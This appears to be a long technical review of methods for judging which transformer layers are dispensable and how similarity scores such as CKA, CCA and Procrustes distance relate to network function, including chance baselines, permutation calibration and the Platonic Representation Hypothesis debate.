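Removing the layers gave different results. Removing layer 14 reduced OLMo's performance by about 41% on MathInstruct but only about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a collection of programming exercises. Removing layer 23 improved Mistral's performance on MathInstruct by about 25% and worsened it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%. To check whether such contrasts were unusual, Hinostroza and colleagues put both scores on a common scale and measured how much each layer's score varied between datasets. The accuracy-based score varied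 more in all three models, and in Pythia it varied more for all 32 layers.

Some of this extra variation must be noise. For Mistral, the cosine averages about a million tokens from each text collection, but each text contributes only one right or wrong answer to the accuracy. Dividing by the full model's accuracy above chance also magnifies the noise when that accuracy is low. The accuracy-based scores fluctuated between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, while the cosine changed smoothly. Hinostroza and colleagues suggest that layers may take on temporary roles as training proceeds, but noise could produce a similar pattern.

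Noise of this kind is far too small to explain the difference between 41% and 1%. It is less clear what the difference means, because the MathInstruct figure measures only how well the model predicts the last token of a maths text. Layer 14 may help OLMo solve the problem, or it may help OLMo predict how these texts usually end. The improvement from deleting layer 23 of Mistral is especially hard to interpret as an improvement at maths.

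A pruning experiment on Llama-3-8B gives better evidence, because it uses ordinary tests. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the model, choosing what to remove by how it affected accuracy on one test, and then tried the smaller model on others. When they chose using MMLU training questions, the smaller model scored 63.0% on MMLU. When they chose using PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it scored 27.8% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Some layers that can be removed without much harm to PIQA accuracy are clearly necessary for MMLU. But tasks also have much in common. When they chose using ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, the smaller model averaged 63.2% over eight tests, compared with 70.0% for the full model.

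Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that language models' use of depth varies with the task, the metric and the model. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a paper on vision models, cites 2026 work on Llama and Qwen by Kim and colleagues, in which the layers that appeared redundant changed substantially with the objective used to identify them. If so, it makes little sense to call a layer redundant without specifying the objective.

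### Does reasoning need all the deep layers?

Hinostroza and colleagues also repeated the reasoning experiment with Llama-3-8B instead of Llama-2-70B. When they chose groups of layers by cosine similarity, they saw much the same pattern as Gromov and colleagues. MMLU scores were stable at first, while HellaSwag and especially GSM8K scores fell early.

They then removed layers one at a time, each time choosing the layer whose removal least reduced accuracy on the task's training questions. HellaSwag accuracy was still above 75% after they had removed 7 of the 32 layers (22%), compared with 78.9% for the full model. GSM8K accuracy hardly fell after they removed two layers.

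This comparison changes both the measure and the way of removing layers. With 32 layers, there are only 26 groups of seven neighbours but about 3.4 million ways to choose any seven layers. If an important layer sits among several dispensable ones, the group method has to remove it along with them or choose a different group. Choosing one layer at a time can leave the important layer in place.

Measuring again after each removal also helps, because a layer's importance depends on which other layers are present. In Mistral, layer 17 was moderately important for MathInstruct at first but became highly important after some later layers were removed. Removing eight layers using their initial accuracy-based scores left the model with an accuracy of 0.22. Recomputing the scores with the same measure after each removal led to a different set of eight and an accuracy of 0.44.

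Hinostroza and colleagues therefore ran a third version, which removed layers one at a time but chose them by the cosine. The early fall on HellaSwag became less abrupt, so part of the original result came from removing neighbouring layers together. They report that their conclusions still held, because choosing by accuracy still gave different results. This comparison is fairer, though the accuracy-based method still has the advantage of using questions from the task with their correct answers.

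These confounds make it hard to tell how much of the difference is due to using cosine similarity, but they don't affect the finding that seven layers can be removed with little effect on HellaSwag performance. That finding shows that the task doesn't need all the layers, regardless of how the seven were chosen. But failing to find a third dispensable layer for GSM8K wouldn't prove that none exists, since removing the least damaging layer at each step can miss better combinations.

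Hinostroza and colleagues present the HellaSwag result as a challenge to the view that reasoning tasks need every layer. Gromov and colleagues made a more cautious claim in their discussion, that the deeper layers "may be useful" for reasoning. The result refutes the stronger claim, at least for Llama-3-8B. It would count against the cautious one only if most of the seven layers were deep, and even then HellaSwag might be a poor test of reasoning. HellaSwag tests whether the model can recognise a plausible continuation, whereas GSM8K requires several steps of arithmetic, and performance on GSM8K remained more fragile. Long calculations may therefore still depend on more layers than recalling a fact does.

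### Larger and newer models

The tested versions of Pythia and Mistral (2023) and OLMo and Llama-3-8B (2024) have at most about 8 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model in the original reasoning experiment has 80 layers, so losing one may well matter less. Gromov and colleagues found that larger and deeper models generally tolerated more layer deletion, but tolerance also varied by model family. MMLU accuracy collapsed after they removed about half the layers from Llama-2 models, but only about 20% from Qwen models. A failure rate measured on three small models could therefore be quite wrong for others.

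Lemoi and colleagues found that removing a single low-scoring layer from Gemma-3-12B, a 2025 model, could be very damaging, so the problem isn't limited to older models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) includes the more recent Qwen3.5 family, but it can't settle whether layers that look alike are dispensable. It compares layers using CKA, which is another similarity score. It also correlates the proportion of a model's depth that is effective with benchmark results, but warns that this correlation is confounded by model family and era, and that even within Qwen3.5, effective depth can't be separated from model size and number of layers.

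The researchers whose conclusions Hinostroza and colleagues revisited don't seem to have replied directly, but He and colleagues published a new version of their study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026). It reports that LLaMA-3-70B lost only 1.8% of its performance when half of its attention parts were removed, while dropping MLPs was catastrophic. Because their method uses the cosine to choose which parts to remove, this result supports the score's usefulness for attention in a much larger model. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) has since applied the same method to models that process images.

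But He and colleagues also found redundant attention layers in randomly initialised models, partly, they suggest, because attention adds little to the stream. A random model performs at chance with or without any given layer, so redundancy there can't mean that the model has learned to do without it. If attention layers barely change the stream's direction even before training, then a high cosine after training results partly from how transformers are built and is weaker evidence of what a particular layer has learned to do.

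## Do networks with similar activations compute the same thing?

Cosine similarity can compare a layer's input and output because both are vectors in the same residual stream. Two separately trained networks don't share coordinates, so researchers compare them with other scores. The best known are CKA, canonical correlation and Procrustes distance. Researchers often take a high CKA between two networks as evidence that they have learned similar and equally useful features.

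### What the scores compare

Let X be the table of one network's activations on N inputs, with one row per input, and let Y be the other network's table for the same inputs. All three scores start by subtracting each column's mean.

Linear CKA is the usual version of CKA. Let K be the N × N table of dot products between the rows of X, and L the same table for Y. Then

CKA = (sum of Kᵢⱼ × Lᵢⱼ) / √(sum of Kᵢⱼ² × sum of Lᵢⱼ²)

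This is the cosine between the two tables, with each table treated as one long vector.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the smaller layer has D neurons, this gives D correlations ρ₁ to ρ_D, and

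mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_D) / D

A variant called projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the sums that are closer to the network's original activations.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting X to match Y as closely as possible:

Procrustes distance = smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖² over all rotations and reflections Q

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) first scales each table so that this sum is 1, which puts the distance between 0 and 2. With that scaling, the scores respond to changes in one network's activations as follows.

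| Change | CKA | Mean CCA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumbering the neurons | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotating or reflecting all activations | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying everything by one positive number | Same | Same | Same |
| Adding one vector to every activation | Same | Same | Same |
| Stretching some directions more than others | Changes | Same | Changes |

Researchers disagree about whether a score should ignore invertible linear transformations, the last row of the table. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues report the argument that it should, because the next layer can undo any such transformation. The main objection is that a layer with more neurons than there are inputs would then match almost any other such layer perfectly.

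Suppose a network's activations vary along ten perpendicular directions, with size 10 along one and size 1 along each of the other nine. A second network is the same except that its activations have size 0.1 along each of those nine. Mean CCA is exactly 1, because CCA ignores changes that stretching the directions again would undo. CKA is still 0.9996, because its formula involves fourth powers of these sizes, so a direction ten times as large counts 10,000 times as much. The Procrustes distance is 0.068, which is small but much easier to notice. None of these scores measures whether later layers use the nine small directions.

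### Same function, different activations

Two networks can compute the same function with different activations, which is easiest to see when each has two linear layers. Such a network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden layer, then multiplies the hidden layer by a matrix W₂, the readout, to get the output. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the hidden layer changes from W₁x to QW₁x, but the output is still W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

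For example, suppose the hidden layer has two numbers and the readout adds them. An input with hidden activation (3, 4) gives 7. If Q multiplies the first number by 100, the activation becomes (300, 4). The new readout divides the first number by 100 before adding, so the output is still 300/100 + 4 = 7. But CKA between the old and new activations can be much lower than 1. If the original activations vary equally in D directions, then as Q stretches one of them more and more, CKA approaches 1/√D, which is 0.71 for two neurons and 0.1 for a hundred.

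Mean CCA would remain at 1, but it has a similar problem with neurons that the readout doesn't use. Suppose two networks each have 100 hidden neurons. In both, the readout uses the same two signals and gives the other 98 neurons a weight of zero. If the activations of those 98 neurons are unrelated between the two networks, mean CCA is about 0.02 on a large set of inputs, even though the outputs are identical.

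Two networks can also have identical hidden activations but compute different things. If the hidden layer stays the same but the readout subtracts the second number instead of adding it, the input that gave 7 now gives −1. All three scores still show perfect similarity, because they depend only on the hidden layer. Applying them to the outputs instead wouldn't help. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a score that ignores column order treats two classifiers as equivalent even if they are certain of different classes. For example, a network that labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat" would get a perfect score when compared with one that is always right.

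In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task as well as possible in a two-layer linear network. Their example task is to place items in a hierarchy of categories. In one optimal solution, the items' hidden activations form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points. They also changed the weights of a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits until its hidden activations for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image.

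### Can the scores detect damage?

Ding and colleagues tested the scores on trained models, mostly versions of BERT, an older language model. They wanted a score to be small for changes that don't matter and large for changes that do.

Ding and colleagues used the random seed, which determines a network's initial weights, as an example of a change that shouldn't matter much. Networks that differ only in their seed tend to make very similar predictions on familiar kinds of data. They took five pairs of 12-layer BERT models with different seeds and compared every layer with every other. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of its partner than from any other layer of its own model, so the seed affected the score more than depth did. CKA did much better, placing the two layer 7s closer together than layer 7 and layer 4 or 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance was in between,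 and could separate layers only when they were four or five apart.

To test a change that should matter, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary, from BERT's last layer. They started with the directions of least variation and measured how accurately a probe could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted the deletion as detectable once the damaged layer scored as less similar to the original than the same layer of a model trained with another seed.

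| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe started at 80% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. By the time CKA showed a larger change than switching seeds produces, only about 23 of the 768 components were left and the probe had lost more than half of its accuracy above chance. This happens because, as in the ten-direction example, the components that vary most dominate CKA, but the smaller ones together can carry a lot of information.

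The experiment measured a probe's accuracy, so it shows that CKA can miss a large loss of information, but not how much worse BERT's own predictions would have been.

Ding and colleagues then tested how well distance tracked differences in function across larger collections of models and layers. In each collection, they took the most accurate representation as a reference and computed the rank correlation between every other representation's distance from this reference and its difference from it in accuracy. The table gives the results for language models.

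| What varies | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
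| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Procrustes distance had the best average by a small margin. It came first in only one row and second in all the others, while CKA and PWCCA each did well in some rows and badly in others. On image models, Procrustes and CKA were practically tied. Procrustes is useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which kind of difference to expect, because it is seldom far behind the best measure.

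The HANS row complicates the first experiment because it shows that models trained with different seeds can behave differently. HANS tests whether a model can tell that one sentence doesn't follow from another when the two share most of their words. The 100 models in this row started from the same pre-trained BERT and had similar accuracy on ordinary data, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. A similarity score that didn't respond at all to differences between seeds would miss this variation.

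The last two rows are the most discouraging, because the accuracy there is the whole model's rather than a probe's, and the models differ from the start of training. These rows are also the closest to comparing two independently trained networks to predict whether they will behave alike on unfamiliar inputs, and the similarity scores help very little with that prediction.

### Changing CKA without changing the answers

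CKA can also drop sharply when hardly anything of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, start with two identical copies of a table of activations. In one copy they leave a fraction p of the inputs in place and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the copies approaches

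p/(1 − p) × (squared length of the unmoved activations' mean) / (average squared length of all activations) × √R

R, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions that the activations occupy, and lies between 1 and the number of neurons. The limit doesn't depend on the direction of the move, because once the gap is huge, the altered copy's table of dot products depends on little except which inputs moved, and CKA compares this grouping with the original activations.

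Moving a single input's activation far enough can bring the similarity score close to zero. Once the means are subtracted, moving one activation is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way, so p = 1/N. With 10,000 inputs, R = 25 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, the score's limit is about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 activations are unchanged.

The outlier has to move a long way for this to happen, in this example dozens of times the typical length of an activation. But a few tokens in language models have massive activations that are about that extreme. If both networks have the same outlier, CKA instead approaches 1 regardless of the remaining inputs. A 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, cited by Davari and colleagues, found that a few dominant inputs were responsible for the high CKA between the later layers of large image networks.

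Moving activations doesn't change the output if the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move, as with the unread third number in the three-block network. Davari and colleagues also moved the activations for one whole class of images in the last hidden layer of a trained classifier, in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA between the original and moved versions fell to almost 0, but a single linear classifier could still sort both with more than 90% accuracy.

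A CKA map is a grid that shows the CKA between every two layers of a network. Researchers use these maps to draw conclusions about how different architectures divide computation among their layers. Davari and colleagues took a network that classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with 85.9% accuracy, and trained it further to match a CKA map of their choice while preserving its original outputs. They produced maps that recognisably depicted a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, and the five networks had accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In another run, they produced a map that showed all the layers as similar, with an accuracy of 85.5%. They also gave a wide network the map of a narrow one, and its accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

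They didn't specify how the optimiser should achieve any of this. The network whose layers all looked alike had moved part of one class far away from everything else, much as in their theorem.

Two networks with equal accuracy can still compute different functions, because they can be wrong about different photographs, but training towards the original outputs makes large differences unlikely. A more important reservation is that nobody ordinarily trains a network to produce a picture of a goblin. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes "are not necessarily encountered in many applications", and say they don't mean to discredit work that uses CKA. They are most worried about models whose training is unknown or inconsistent, such as downloaded pre-trained models. For those, it is hard to rule out that something in the training has shifted a group of activations.

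### When does the task determine the hidden layer?

If so many hidden layers are compatible with the same function, it is surprising that similarity scores track function at all. Braun and colleagues offer an explanation based on noise.

A network with one hidden neuron that should output 1 when the input is 1 can have weights of 1 and 1, or 100 and 1/100. Noise in the input reaches the output multiplied by the product of the weights, which is 1 in both cases, so neither network is more robust to it. Noise in the weights affects the second network much more. An error in each weight is multiplied by the other weight, so if both weights have noise of the same variance, the variance of the output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 2 for the first network and about 10,000 for the second.

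The same holds for two-layer linear networks of any size. The expected loss from input noise depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the function the network computes. The expected loss from weight noise depends on the total squared size of the hidden activations plus that of the readout weights. For a given function, the networks that minimise this sum differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer. They therefore all have the same dot products between the inputs' hidden activations, and CKA between any two of them is 1. Braun and colleagues found that good performance on new data doesn't have this effect, since the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset can still have almost any hidden layer.

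But even networks that are as robust as possible to weight noise can have the same hidden layer and compute different functions. If one of them learns the task with two labels swapped, its most robust hidden layer has the same table of dot products as it would with the original labels. So although the task constrains the hidden layer, we can't tell from the dot products which function the network computes.

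The theorem covers only linear networks, but simulations with nonlinear ones gave similar results. Braun and colleagues trained digit classifiers from small initial weights, then altered them without changing the function they computed, for instance by rescaling neurons or adding ones with no outgoing weights. The altered networks deteriorated faster when noise was added to their weights. Ordinary training may favour the more robust solutions, partly because it often keeps weights small. That would explain why CKA is informative about many normally trained networks, even though networks can easily be trained to produce misleading scores. Braun and colleagues regard this preference for robust solutions as a tendency of particular training methods, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

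*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies models that compute logits as language models do, from a final activation and one fixed vector per label. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough, their final activations must be linear transformations of each other, so their mean CCA would be 1.

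Two models can produce *nearly* the same probabilities from very different activations. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models in which the label vectors, and the clusters of activations near them, were arranged in different orders. When they lengthened the label vectors to make both models more confident, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA stayed at about 0.001. Once the correct label gets almost all the probability, how the models rank the remaining labels hardly affects the divergence, even though it is still reflected in the arrangement of the activations.

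They saw a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but mean CCA was only 0.55. The classifiers performed almost equally well, but their outputs differed, with a divergence of about 1.1. The final activations also had only two dimensions, so all ten classes had to share a plane and each could have few neighbours.

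Nielsen and colleagues did find a stricter distance between outputs that limits how different the activations can be. It compares log probabilities, so unlikely labels count too. If this distance is e and the final activation has M numbers, their dissimilarity measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most 2Me. This limit is informative only if e is below 0.25 when M = 2, or below 0.00012 when M = 4,096, as in a medium-sized language model. Even the CIFAR-10 classifiers were too far apart for the guarantee to apply.

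### What could be read out and what is

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) conclude that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity, which seems to contradict much of the above. Yet the network that subtracts instead of adding computes a different function from the original, even though its hidden layer is exactly the same.

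The two results are compatible because "function" means something different in each. For Braun and colleagues, a network's function is the output it gives for each input. Almudévar and Ortega call two layers functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the right answer. The networks' outputs would agree only if each network had a perfect readout, able to extract everything relevant from its layer. Almudévar and Ortega call two layers representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input. Since the input determines the right answer, such layers must also contain the same information about the answer. Their conclusion that representational similarity implies functional similarity therefore follows almost directly from the definitions.

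By this definition the adding and subtracting networks are functionally similar for every task, because their hidden layers are identical. In practice, Almudévar and Ortega test for similarity using stitching, which means training a small connecting layer to feed one network's activations into the rest of the other network. The score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiving network's own accuracy, taking the lower of the two directions. Here the connecting layer can pass the activations on unchanged, so the score is 1 in both directions and the networks also count as similar by this test. Their result is therefore about whether one layer could replace another. That is useful for reusing part of a network, but it doesn't show that the two networks compute the same thing.

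Their theorem also assumes that each layer can reproduce the other without loss, which no realistic CKA score establishes. They also studied imperfect similarity, estimating how often stitching preserved more than 95% of the accuracy across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. The proportion approached 100% as representational similarity approached 1. It was also often high when similarity was low, which supports the "not necessary" half of the claim.

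The similarity score in that experiment was the share of one layer's variance that a suitable transformation of the other could explain, measured in both directions and taking the lower value. CKA agreed closely with the version of this score that allows only rotation, reflection and rescaling (R² = 0.94), at least for simple fully connected networks. But close agreement over many pairs doesn't rule out large gaps in particular cases. In the ten-direction example, CKA is 0.9996 while the explained variance is 0.93. The study also didn't include any transformers, and Ding and colleagues found that CKA hardly changed in a transformer when most components were removed.

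If two networks give different outputs for the same input, either their activations differ somewhere or their final readouts do. Klabunde and colleagues therefore expect a clear functional difference to show up in a suitable representational score, unless the final layer accounts for it. Similar outputs are harder to interpret, since they may only mean that the test inputs were easy.

### How the scores compare across more networks

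*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison so far. The benchmark applies 24 similarity scores to 14 architectures trained on seven datasets of text, images and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

Two of its six tests check whether the score for a pair of models tracks the difference in their accuracy or in their individual predictions. The other four rely on differences expected from how the models were made. Three of these check whether a score can distinguish models trained on correct labels from those trained on random ones, models that learned to rely on a planted shortcut from those that didn't, and models trained with different amounts of distortion in their data. The last checks whether a score rates layers as less similar when they are further apart in a network. The table gives some results for BERT on film reviews and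 for ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher is always better, and the maximum is 1.

| Test | BERT: CKA | BERT: Procrustes | BERT: PWCCA | ResNet18: CKA | ResNet18: Procrustes | ResNet18: PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
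| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Distorted data | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

PWCCA orders the layers of BERT perfectly but largely fails to order those of ResNet18. CKA and Procrustes distance separate the image models that rely on a shortcut from those that don't, but do poorly on the same test with BERT. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first of the 24 scores for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance was always in the top half, much as Ding and colleagues had found. The best score for images was Jaccard similarity, a little-used measure of how much each input's nearest neighbours overlap between the two networks.

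These rankings are more useful than the individual correlations in the first two rows. Each correlation uses the 45 pairs formed by ten models. Every model appears in nine pairs, so the pairs are far from independent, and a correlation of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. The models also differ only in their seeds, so their accuracies may be too close for any score to predict the differences between them. Differences in individual predictions are a better target, since two models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

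The other four tests have a different weakness. Training on random labels surely changes what a network learns, but a score can detect how a network was made without detecting what it computes. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) has the same weakness, because it judges scores by whether they group image models with the same architecture and type of training. It found that different scores often give conflicting results, and that combining them separates the groups better than using one alone.

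Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, suggest that comparing single layers is part of the problem. Their score, AD-CKA, combines several layers of each network before comparing the networks. It turns each layer's table of similarities between inputs into a table of probabilities of stepping from one input to another, then multiplies these probability tables together. In the product, two inputs are strongly linked if a chain of such steps, one per layer, is likely to lead from one to the other.

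On the accuracy test, ordinary CKA had a correlation of 0.48 for SmolLM2, a newer language model, but −0.06 for BERT and −0.20 for VGG19, an image model. AD-CKA had positive correlations for all three models, at 0.58, 0.43 and 0.10 respectively. It also beat the best previous results on the hardest comparisons from Ding and colleagues, reaching 0.41 for antonyms, up from 0.24, and 0.20 for numbers, up from 0.12.

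The improvement depends partly on choosing the right layers. For the language models, layers spread across the whole network best predicted differences in accuracy, while the deepest layers best predicted differences in individual outputs. Someone who didn't already know which kind of difference mattered would have to guess which layers to use. A rank correlation of 0.41 also still leaves many pairs of networks in the wrong order, so when the outputs are available, comparing them directly is a much better way to tell whether two networks give the same answers.

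## How high would the score be by chance?

Two tables of unrelated random numbers can have a CKA of 0.8 if they are wide enough, so a CKA of 0.8 between two networks may or may not be evidence that they are similar. To tell, researchers need to compare it with a null baseline, the score that the measure gives for unrelated data.

### Why unrelated activations don't score zero

CKA multiplies each entry in one network's table of dot products by the matching entry in the other's and adds up the results. If the networks are unrelated, matching entries for two different inputs have opposite signs about as often as the same sign, so their products tend to cancel. But each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is always positive. The diagonal products can't cancel, so the total is positive even when the networks have nothing in common.

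Suppose both networks have d neurons, and every activation is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Statisticians call such activations isotropic, because they vary equally in all directions. Each diagonal entry is a sum of d squares, so it is about d. Each off-diagonal entry averages 0, and its square averages d. With n inputs,

sum of Kᵢⱼ × Lᵢⱼ ≈ n × d × d = nd²

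sum of squares in either table ≈ n × d² + n² × d = nd(n + d)

CKA ≈ nd² / nd(n + d) = d/(n + d)

Subtracting the column means changes this only slightly. With d = 4,096, as in a medium-sized language model, and n = 1,024 inputs, chance alone gives a score of 4,096/5,120 = 0.8. With d = 768, as in BERT, and 10,000 inputs, it gives 768/10,768 = 0.07. Lowering the wider model's chance score to 0.01 would take about 400,000 inputs.

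The two tables being compared don't have to be the same width. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had 10 to 250,000 columns. The chance level, according to an approximate formula they quote, is 0.07 for the narrowest table and 0.71 for the widest.

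Real activations are not isotropic, and this usually lowers the baseline. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one network's n inputs are shuffled, the average CKA is exactly √(R₁R₂)/(n − 1). R₁ and R₂ are the two participation ratios, roughly the number of directions that each network's activations occupy. Two layers with 4,096 neurons each but participation ratios of 25 have a chance level of about 0.02 on 1,024 inputs. The formula d/(n + d) is therefore close to a worst case, and the baseline for a particular pair of layers has to be calculated from their activations.

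The inflation does little harm if every comparison has the same baseline, since the ranking stays the same. It matters when someone compares scores across layers, models or datasets with different baselines. The inflation also affects networks that really are similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for two networks that share a fixed amount of signal, CKA on a fixed number of inputs rises towards 1 as the networks get wider.

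Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids the problem. For each input, it lists the k inputs with the closest activations in each network, finds the proportion that the two lists share, and averages this over all n inputs. If the networks are unrelated, each input on the first list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the second, so this is also the expected overlap. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is about 0.01, however wide the networks are.

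### Picking the best of many layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This inflates the score in a second way, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than their average.

A 32-layer network and a 24-layer network have 768 pairs of layers to compare. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Two networks with two layers each have only four pairs, so the highest would be about 1 standard deviation above the mean. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than 768, but it still tends to grow with depth. In a simulation with random activations, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA rose steadily as the number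 of layers increased from 2 to 128.

Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so raw similarity scores will rise somewhat with model size even if the networks have nothing in common.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both kinds of inflation with a permutation test, which works for almost any similarity score:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired inputs. If the reported score will be the highest among all pairs of layers, compute that.
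2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for one network, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Each activation now sits opposite the other network's activation for an unrelated input.
3. Compute the score again in exactly the same way, including the search for the highest pair. Repeat this with at least 200 different shuffles.
4. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and use the value 95% of the way up as the threshold. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
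5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1. Scores below the threshold also become 0.

The last step is

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Suppose two wide networks have a CKA of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.81, while two narrow ones have a CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.07. The calibrated scores are 0.04/0.19 = 0.21 for the wide pair and 0.23/0.93 = 0.25 for the narrow pair, so the narrow pair now scores slightly higher.

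If the networks are unrelated, the calibrated score has at most a 5% chance of being above zero. This guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video are not, so they would need a more restricted shuffle. The procedure takes little compute because it only reorders the existing activations. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card.

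### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, they converge on one shared representation of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Much of the evidence came from similarity scores between language models and vision models, which were higher for better language models.

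Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison using calibrated scores. They used the same 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, and 204 pairs of models, each made up of a vision model and a language model from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA or LLaMA family. For each pair of models, they took the highest score among all pairs of layers. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with the language model's capability.

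| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (fewer pairs of models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global scores, which depend on the distances between all the inputs, lost much of their trend, while neighbour overlap kept it. But all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. So text and image models still agreed globally, but most of the evidence that this agreement grows with capability disappeared.

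Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that depends mainly on the exact distances between very close inputs, and most pairs of models scored no higher than chance. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on how near. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Two replies appeared within the year. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object that neighbour overlap on 1,024 inputs is a coarse test, because a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the collection and may share only a broad subject with the picture. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. With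 a million inputs, better language models no longer had clearly higher overlap with vision models, although the trend returned when the number of neighbours compared was 1% of the collection.

An overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million inputs, but more than 99% of the neighbours still differ. A score can therefore be far above chance even when there is very little agreement. Koepke and colleagues suggest a more useful comparison, with the score between two good models of the same kind. On photographs with long captions, CKA between text and image models reached 83–92% of the level for pairs of vision models, while a score based on the rank order of all the distances reached only 51–58%.

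Shi and colleagues agree that a larger collection makes the test finer, which explains at least part of the fall. They also question whether calibration removed a real trend in CKA. The layer with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold for a maximum, but the real maximum may come from a different layer.

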